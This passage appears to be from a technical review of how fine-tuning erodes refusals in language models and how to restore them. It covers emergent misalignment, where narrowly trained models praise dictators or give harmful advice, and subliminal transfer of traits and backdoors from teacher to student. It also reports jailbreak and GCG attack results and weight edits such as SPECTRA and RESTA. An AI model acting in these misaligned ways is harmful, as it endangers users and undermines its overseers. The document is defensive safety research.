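Real refusals did better in a 2023 experiment, in which Qi and colleagues mixed pairs of harmful requests and refusals into the Alpaca data before training GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers after training was 31.8% with no such pairs, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more than 250 pairs made little further difference, and the model remained about four times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer.

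The choice of data probably explains much of what went wrong with replay. Settling this would require repeating the 216-run study with more seeds, replaying refusals instead of general conversations. The model itself could generate the refusals, as in the ThinkSafe method of Lee and colleagues.

### Filtering and reformatting the domain data

A developer can also change the domain data instead of the training method. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a filter that needs a few dozen trusted examples from the field and a public set of harmful ones. The filter records the original chat model's internal activations on every example. An optimiser then weights the domain examples so that, as a whole, they lie close to the trusted set and far from the harmful one. The developer trains mostly on the examples with the highest weights. The paper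 reports safer models with competitive scores on the tasks. The filter suits data that may contain harmful examples. It has less to remove from a clean set of contract summaries, though training on those can also weaken refusals.

Reformatting keeps every example but rewrites the answers. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that one data set, which covered Singaporean culture and had neatly itemised answers, did little harm to the models trained on it. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite the answers in a medical set and a Python set in the same style without changing their meaning, and tested three models on 5,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.

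| Training data | Plain requests (%) | Jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 |
| Medical | 15.3 | 95.8 |
| Medical, reformatted | 4.5 | 70.3 |
| Medical, reformatted, no role-play | 3.0 | 45.7 |
| Python | 4.3 | 73.4 |
| Python, reformatted | 2.7 | 36.7 |

The fourth row also removes text that gives the model a role to play, which can replace the identity it learned in safety training. References to being an AI had the opposite effect. The Singaporean set contained thousands of phrases such as "as an AI". When the researchers put its answers in the plainer medical format but kept those phrases, Llama-3 complied with 3.1% of plain requests, compared with 39.3% without the phrases.

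Reformatting helped other models less. Mistral's rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 41.2% after medical training, and reformatting only brought it down to 37.7%. The benefit of reformatting also conflicts with a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which, according to Fraser and colleagues, found that examples with lists and bullet points were among the most damaging. Perhaps the list format matters less than whether the answer resembles the model's own writing, since a Llama model rewrote the answers and Llama-3 benefited most. This explanation would also fit the finding that models lose little safety when they train on their own answers.

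### The earlier model as teacher

All the methods so far try to prevent or limit damage. A developer who still has the original chat model can instead let the damage happen, then repair it by using the original as a teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes one such experiment. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well.

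The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, on the documents. They measured knowledge with questions about the company and instruction-following with IF-eval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Training on documents alone raised the knowledge score from 18% to 43% but cut the instruction-following score from 85% to 45%.

The researchers first tried to keep the model from losing its ability to follow instructions. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still forgot some of its earlier training. They then mixed in chat data, using Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection. When chat made up at least 30% of the mix, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no proportion preserved all of it.

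The repair stage used on-policy distillation on Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and reverse KL as the loss. It used none of the company's documents.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge (%) | Instruction-following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, after distillation | 41 | 83 |

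The final model had nearly all the knowledge of the documents-only version and nearly all the original's ability to follow instructions. The second result came mostly from mixing in chat data, which made a difference of 34 points, while distillation added four. Thinking Machines did not report trying to repair the version that had dropped to 45%, which would have been a harder test.

The researchers also showed why a live teacher might work better than saved answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, it became worse at following instructions. They suggest that each small batch differs by chance from the model's average output, so training shifts the model slightly, and the saved answers then no longer match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers, and training keeps moving it back toward the fixed teacher.

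The experiment did not measure safety. IF-eval can check whether a model keeps to a word limit, but not whether it refuses to help someone hide assets. A model that gets better at following instructions might even follow more of the harmful ones.

### The same idea tested on refusals

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (July 2026), Guo, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on a mixture of database queries and 1,500 harmful examples, which taught the models a useful skill but removed most of their safeguards. To restore refusals, they then trained a student model with two frozen teachers. The student matched the original chat model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on database queries, so that it would keep the skill.

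| Model | Attack success: original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Repaired (%) | Query accuracy: fine-tuned (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 | 69.3 | 68.9 |

These figures are for models that used their normal chat template throughout. The repair restored refusals almost completely, with no real loss of the skill. When the repair and the test used a plain template instead, query accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, and attacks on Llama succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the original model in that format.

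This is the closest test so far of Thinking Machines' idea on safeguards, but the damage came from deliberately harmful data, whereas a hospital or law firm would usually start with harmless data. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm also trains on stored examples rather than on answers the student generates. The success therefore supports using the original model as a teacher, but gives little evidence about whether on-policy training is the best way to do it. The developer also has to supply harmful requests, which the company-documents experiment did not include.

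On-policy training has its own risks for models that reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation made five reasoning models worse on long chains of reasoning when the teacher copy was given extra information, such as the solution to a maths problem. The earlier-model method gives its teacher no such hints, so it may avoid the problem, but anyone who repairs a medical reasoning model this way should retest its reasoning as well as its refusals. Some methods avoid retraining, such as the weight edit in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

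## Experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

The fine-tuned models described so far mostly became more willing to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that had a security flaw. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it also told users to electrocute themselves.

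In the original study, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance (quoted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The researchers picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

In the study's control, the requests said that the vulnerable code was for a security course, and training on nearly the same programs caused much less misalignment. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

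Refusal tests can miss misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran a standard jailbreak test on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. A medical model could therefore keep refusing dangerous requests and still give harmful advice.

### Bad medical and legal advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Correct answers had no such effect.

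Some training answers were obviously wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health training answers were subtly wrong, whereas with code it took three-quarters.

Smaller models can be affected just as badly. Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study by Chua and colleagues that used bad medical, legal and security data. After training on the bad medical data, Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B between 0% and 9%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), training on bad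 career advice made OLMo 3 7B misaligned about 45% of the time. A random 5% of that data, or 295 examples, produced a similar rate.

How misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the type of task than on the field. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined each of three fields (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. On this evidence, a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading medical summaries.

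### Replications and failures in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds, and counted it as misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with one.

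Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models. Part of that result may not be misalignment spreading to a new area, because the test covers harm and safety, which dangerous medical advice also concerns. Seven of the 12 models got worse on TruthfulQA, which is further from the training data.

The researchers also tested whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

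Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 data sets. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so a model that went from 50% to 70% bad behaviour would score 0.4. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The study found no clear relationship between model size and vulnerability, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more vulnerable.

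The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but the training may have had less effect overall on one of them, Qwen3.8-27B. That model has an unusual design, and LoRA changed the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 blocks. Each combination of model and data had only one seed.

Some failures to replicate may come from the choice of questions. In the same study, models trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on the eight original questions but became noticeably more discriminatory on a larger test. Nadaf's result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version meant for teaching. That version was the key control in the original finding, but here it did not reduce misaligned answers.

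The evidence is therefore weaker for insecure code than for bad advice, where training has misaligned models from several families. The bad-advice experiments are more relevant to medicine and law, although they used deliberately wrong answers and a hospital's data would be mostly correct.

### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many simpler features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice and picked the thousand, out of 2.1 million, whose activations had risen most. They added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest from the misaligned models' activations.

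The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character is one way to make bad medical advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

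The feature may be useful as an early warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

Nadaf found a related structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Blocking this structure throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result doesn't show that a developer could keep a narrow skill while preventing its side effects.

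*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's activations and on particular data sets. The objection is partly fair, since Wang and colleagues and Nadaf each studied one model. Still, the toxic persona feature separated aligned from misaligned versions of GPT-4o in every field tested, which suggests that it is related to the cause of the misalignment.

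### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of the second training, or about 120 examples by their count, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to the original fault. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

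Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster repair. Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned by training on risky financial advice, recovered within 40 good examples and then seemed to resist being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could be misaligned again.

Askin and colleagues found further evidence that misalignment is easy to repair. In their experiments, good examples from almost any combination of field and task brought it close to zero. A developer who finds misalignment can probably reduce it easily, but should test the repaired model on the original task as well as on general questions.

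### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a fault from a teacher whose answers look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers under a system prompt that describes it as loving a particular animal. A filter removes everything except numbers. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, trains on the filtered lists without the prompt, and may then name that animal as its favourite.

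In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The table shows the rate under different system prompts for students that were trained by a wolf-loving teacher, using LoRA at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt (%) | Tested with no prompt (%) | Tested with ChatGPT prompt (%) |
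|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The preference was strong only when training and testing used the same named identity. A hospital could therefore miss an inherited trait if it tested a student model under one system prompt and deployed it under another.

The effect was also weaker at very low and very high LoRA ranks, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for full fine-tuning in three models. Shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

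Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, that change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

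Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. So if the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because the same change to the weights would affect each one differently.

The theorem covers only one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits, compared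 with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy dropped to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. They trained all of the network's weights, so subliminal learning can't be purely a product of LoRA.

### A teacher with a hidden fault

Filtering the teacher's answers is not enough to protect a student that shares the teacher's starting weights. The student can pick up more than a trivial preference, such as a love of wolves. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also pick up learned capabilities and backdoors, and Askin and colleagues transferred misalignment from teacher to student through harmless requests. The misalignment transferred even in on-policy distillation, and more strongly than when students trained on the teacher's written answers. Tang and Yen had found that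 caution transferred less strongly in on-policy distillation than through written answers, so on-policy distillation may protect a student from some faults, but a developer can't rely on it.

A developer should test the teacher for misalignment before distilling from it, then test the student under the system prompt it will have in use. Choosing a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk, since *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. These steps help little with faults that nobody has thought to test for. One possible approach to those, from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), is to train the same model on several data sets from one teacher and look for a small change common to all the weight updates.

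Good behaviour may not pass to students as easily as bad behaviour, although the theorem makes no distinction between good and bad traits. The theorem covers only changes in the teacher since the two models had the same weights. If a hospital's teacher and student are both copies of one chat model, they already share its safeguards, so the teacher has no additional caution to pass on. If the student comes from a different family, the theorem doesn't apply. Even where it does apply, it gives no minimum size for the effect, which could be far too small to make a student refuse anything.

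The earlier experiments on harmless data give little reason to expect more. Budathoki and colleagues' student models refused less often after training, and the caution that Tang and Yen passed on to theirs did not clearly extend to refusals.

### A prompt used only in training

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues propose a method for developers who know that their training data contain an unwanted trait but can't remove it. The developer adds a system prompt instructing the model to show the trait to the training examples, then leaves the prompt out when the model is in use.

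In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. When tested on general requests, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples only. When tested without that prompt, the new model never answered in Spanish.

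The likely reason is that the prompt already makes Spanish answers probable, so the training loss does little to increase the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish. The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misalignment from three data sets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall in misalignment from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. The same effect may also explain the original control, since a request for vulnerable code to use in teaching gives an innocent reason for the flaw.

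Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts, including a short one about writing code, could still bring out misalignment in the inoculated models. Anyone who controls the prompt could do the same, which is a serious weakness in a model whose weights are public.

Inoculation is almost the reverse of context distillation, because the student sees the prompt during training and so has less need to learn the behaviour without it. A developer who left a safety prompt in the student's training examples might therefore accidentally inoculate the model against caution, leaving it careful with the prompt but less so without it.

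### Whether good behaviour spreads

The most direct test so far is *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Mistral-7B to be helpful without any safety training, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model had written the safe answers by following one of four constitutions, three of them based on traditional ethical theories.

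All eight of these narrowly trained models became much safer on HarmBench as a whole. They also improved in categories that the researchers had kept out of the training data, such as weapons for the models trained on harassment. The least successful model's rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points, but it still responded unsafely to at least a third of requests. Models trained on a mixture of categories did better.

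HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model could improve its score by refusing everything. A second test suggests that the training changed more than refusals. For example, models trained on answers from a consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules, although their training examples covered only harmful requests.

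Good behaviour can therefore spread, at least from one kind of refusal to another. This may be an easy case, because refusing to help with harassment is much the same task as refusing to help with a weapon, and Askin and colleagues found that bad behaviour spreads most readily within a task. Asking a patient when they took their last dose has less in common with telling a divorcing client what to disclose, and even less with writing a safe database query.

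The repair experiments are also encouraging, since training on good health advice almost eliminated the effects of training GPT-4o on insecure code. But GPT-4o had behaved well before the insecure code training, so the health advice may have restored old behaviour without teaching anything new. Training on good answers to harmless questions can also weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with the Alpaca dataset. None of these experiments taught a model to be careful in medicine and then measured how careful it was in law or software.

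## Weight edits that restore refusals after specialisation

Nearly all the repairs described so far need more training. A developer can instead calculate a change to a specialist model's weights and apply it once. The edited model needs no safety prompt and takes no longer to answer. Most research on these edits concerns refusals, because researchers have found a simple way to locate them inside a model.

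### The refusal direction

While a model reads a request, it keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token, and every layer adds to that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged each group and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

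Adding r to the activations of a harmless request moves them towards the region where the activations of harmful requests usually lie. The researchers calculated one candidate for r for each pair of layer and template token, using the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer.

A difference between averages might reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the requests, so each candidate direction was tested on 64 more requests. The chosen direction had to strongly influence refusal, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Changing the model along that direction had to leave its predictions on harmless requests almost the same, with a KL divergence below 0.1. Directions from the last fifth of the layers were excluded because those layers are too close to the choice of words.

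The method found a working refusal direction in all 13 chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma-7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Using the direction to strengthen refusals therefore requires keeping it from affecting harmless requests.

### How SPECTRA edits a matrix

SPECTRA, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues introduced in November 2026 in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, is meant to restore refusals in a chat model that has been fine-tuned for one field. It takes the refusal direction of the original general model and adds it to the weights of the fine-tuned version. The edit changes at most two matrices in a single layer. One produces the output of attention, which combines information from different tokens, and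 the other produces the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately.

Let W be one of these matrices, so that an input x produces the output h = Wx. The researchers first run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and collect the outputs h. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to rank the directions in which these outputs are largest, and keep the top ones. The projection Π keeps the part of a vector along those directions and discards the rest, so ΠW is the part of W most active on harmful requests.

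They then replace W with

W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

where α sets the strength of the edit and r has length 1. Multiplying both sides by x gives the new output:

h′ = W′x = Wx + α r rᵀΠWx = h + α(rᵀΠh) r

The scalar rᵀΠh measures how far the preserved part of h already points along the refusal direction, so the edit amplifies an existing signal.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, r = (1, 0), Π keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, and α = 0.5. A harmful request produces the activation h = (2, 1). Then Πh = (2, 0) and rᵀΠh = 2, so the edit adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the first number, and the result is (3, 1). A harmless request with the activation h = (0, 1) has Πh = (0, 0), so the edit leaves it unchanged.

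Real harmless requests will seldom have a first number of exactly zero. The activation (1, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), so it receives half the push that the harmful request received. The activation (2, 5) receives the full push even if the request is harmless, because the formula has no threshold and ignores the second number. A nurse's question about a lethal dose might well produce an activation like (2, 5).

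The projection is also less selective than the example suggests. In the Llama models, Π kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions, so a large part of any harmless activation is likely to pass through it. In one medical model, Chhabra and colleagues found that the push at the last token before the answer was much larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The difference was small when they used the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction instead of the general model's. Much of the protection for harmless requests therefore seems to come from using the general model's direction.

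That choice also affected resistance to attack. The researchers tested a medical version of Llama-2-7B with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. With a simpler version of the edit that omits Π, the general model's direction cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The result also depended on the layer. Fine-tuning had moved the best layer for detecting refusal from the 14th to the 13th, and adding the general model's direction at the 14th left the rate at 20%.

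Fine-tuning had weakened the refusal signal by about a quarter, and almost all of that loss came from earlier layers. SPECTRA compensates at a later layer without repairing the earlier ones.

### Results in medicine, law and finance

The researchers edited five publicly available specialist models and sent each model harmful requests from its field. They also repeated the GCG attack and counted how many of 1,000 harmless instructions the models refused.

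| Specialist model | Attack success in its field: before (%) | After (%) | GCG: before (%) | After (%) | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 | 31 | 6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 | 6.5 | 66 | 43 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 | 7.0 | 62 | 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 | 36 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 | 66 | 1 | +1.3 |

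These are large improvements for an edit that used no safety data from medicine, law or finance. Scores on two sets of medical questions did not change, and scores on legal and financial tasks rose or fell by about three points or less.

The financial version of Llama 2 gained very little from the weight edit. The number of harmful requests in its own field that succeeded fell from 12 to 10 out of 142. An attack that manipulates how the model samples its words (29.0%) and one that mutates known jailbreaks (7.8%) both succeeded exactly as often as before. For the financial Gemma, the success rate of TAP, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, rose from 8% to 10%. GCG still succeeded against the legal Llama 43% of the time.

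Before the edit, all three Llama models had refused all 100 plain harmful requests, so they had not lost their general ability to refuse. The study doesn't report how the original chat models did on the same tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be new behaviour rather than behaviour that fine-tuning had removed.

The false-refusal result is encouraging but comes from an easy test. The 1,000 harmless instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless requests used to calculate the refusal direction. Few everyday instructions resemble a dangerous medical question. A fairer test would use harmless requests written to look harmful, like those in Health-ORSC-Bench.

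The models are also old for late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 2 from 2024, and neither writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each specialist model needed its own settings. For the attention matrix, α was 0.07 in the medical Llama, 0.1 in the legal and financial ones and 0.01 in both Gemma models. The researchers describe the tuning as mild, but if they tuned against the attacks they report, new users should expect somewhat worse results. They did not test a coding model.

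### Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and RESTA

Three earlier methods also edit a fine-tuned model without repeating its domain training. They differ from SPECTRA mainly in how much they change the model and what the developer needs to use them.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs besides the specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | One or two matrices in one layer | The original chat model, plus harmful and harmless requests |
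| Safe LoRA | LoRA updates in selected layers | The base and chat versions of the model, but no data |
| SafeMERGE | LoRA updates in selected layers | The base and chat versions, plus a LoRA adapter trained on safe answers |
| RESTA | All the trained weights | The chat model and a deliberately unsafe copy of it |

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) start from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's, V = W_chat − W_base, which they assume captures what safety training added. For each layer, the method projects the LoRA update onto the space that V defines, and replaces the update with its projection if the two point in sufficiently different directions. This replacement was needed in about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B.

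*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to pick layers but then blends in a second update, a safety adapter trained on between 100 and 2,500 safety examples. The safety adapter can be reused across fields, as in the 216-run study. But merging in that study changed every layer that had an adapter, whereas SafeMERGE leaves most of the domain training unchanged if few layers fail the comparison.

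*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) describes a simpler method, RESTA. The researchers train a copy of the chat model to answer harmful questions and subtract its weights from the original's. They then add half of this difference to the specialist model's weights. The drawback is that a hospital using RESTA would have to create a harmful model and keep it secure.

Djuhera and colleagues compared RESTA, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE on models fine-tuned with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6% and its rate of harmful answers from 5.0% to 12.5%. RESTA reduced the harmful rate to 5.8% but lowered accuracy to 57.1%, losing nearly all the gain from fine-tuning. Safe LoRA kept accuracy at 71.4% but reduced the harmful rate only to 10.7%. SafeMERGE kept accuracy at 72.2% and reduced the harmful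 rate to 8.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMERGE beat both other methods on accuracy and safety.

Chhabra and colleagues report less favourable results for SafeMERGE. In their comparison, it raised false refusals by 11 to 19 points, while SPECTRA changed them by 1.3 points at most. Djuhera and colleagues' main results would not have shown this increase because they cover harmful answers and general ability but not false refusals. However, Chhabra and colleagues developed SPECTRA, and a stronger or weaker merge might have given a different figure for SafeMERGE.

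Of these four methods, only RESTA has a coding result. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming tasks with LoRA, after which it answered 29.7% of the harmful questions in one collection. RESTA reduced this to 8.7%. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, RESTA reduced the harmful rate from 13.4% to 1.5%, and the model solved one fewer problem. These results suggest that a weight edit can strengthen refusals in a coding model with little loss of coding ability, but the harmful questions did not test whether the code it writes is secure.

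### Steering while the model runs

Run-time steering adds the same kind of direction to the activations while the model answers, without changing the weights. Like a weight edit, it needs no prompt. SPECTRA's edit has the same effect as adding r with a strength of α(rᵀΠh), but because W′ is the same size as W, the edited model needs no extra computation.

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes CREST, a steering method that adds work to every query. The specialist model first writes a short trial answer. CREST scores the activations for signs of harm, uses the score to set the steering strength, and adds a safety direction to several layers during the first part of the real answer. The model then finishes without steering. The direction comes from a separate chat model, which can belong to a different family.

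CREST is useful when a developer has a specialist model but not the chat model it came from, which SPECTRA, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE all require. Gan and colleagues report safety gains of up to 22.2% in models for code and maths. The medical models were already safe and remained so after CREST was applied.

An older approach, which mixes a guide model's token probabilities into the specialist's, can sharply reduce accuracy. With Qwen3-8B as the guide, a maths model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The guide made the maths model keep writing after it had finished its answer, and 84.8% of the answers marked wrong contained the right number earlier in the text.

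Chhabra and colleagues also tested steering on their five models. Constant steering raised false refusals by 94 points on average, and a version that steers only when a request looks harmful raised them by 62. Those settings were clearly too strong, since they made the models refuse nearly everything, so the results are weak evidence of how well-tuned steering would perform. Better tuning would not fix the more lasting problem, which is that whoever runs the model can switch steering off, just as they can delete a prompt.

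### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both assume that the difference between a chat model and its base model identifies a part of the weights devoted to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models and found no such part.

The researchers first trained chat models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of V. These directions mattered for both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for harmful training than for maths. When the researchers kept a quarter of the directions in Llama-3.2-1B, maths accuracy was 21% with the main directions and 16% to 17% with random ones. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.29 with the main directions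 and at most 3.11 with random ones.

Next they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the main directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. They also measured how much the different updates overlapped. The harmful update reversed the effect of safety training, so it should have shared directions with the safety update if safety had its own directions in the weights. Instead, it overlapped more with the maths update than with the safety update. Finally, the activations from two sets of harmful requests were not consistently more similar to each other than to those from maths problems.

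The differences in the first experiment are modest, and the useful task was always maths, but the four results agree and undermine the usual explanation of why Safe LoRA works. It may work mostly by shrinking the fine-tuning update, which would limit any change in behaviour, good or bad. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method of the same type, describes its safety subspace as "only a proxy" that may be mixed up with other learning.

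*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, reports that safety training with LoRA produced updates nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions, with a similarity usually below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 when all the weights were trained. So how separable safety is may depend on how the developer added it. But an update that is separate from a model's existing abilities could still overlap with what the model later learns from medical data.

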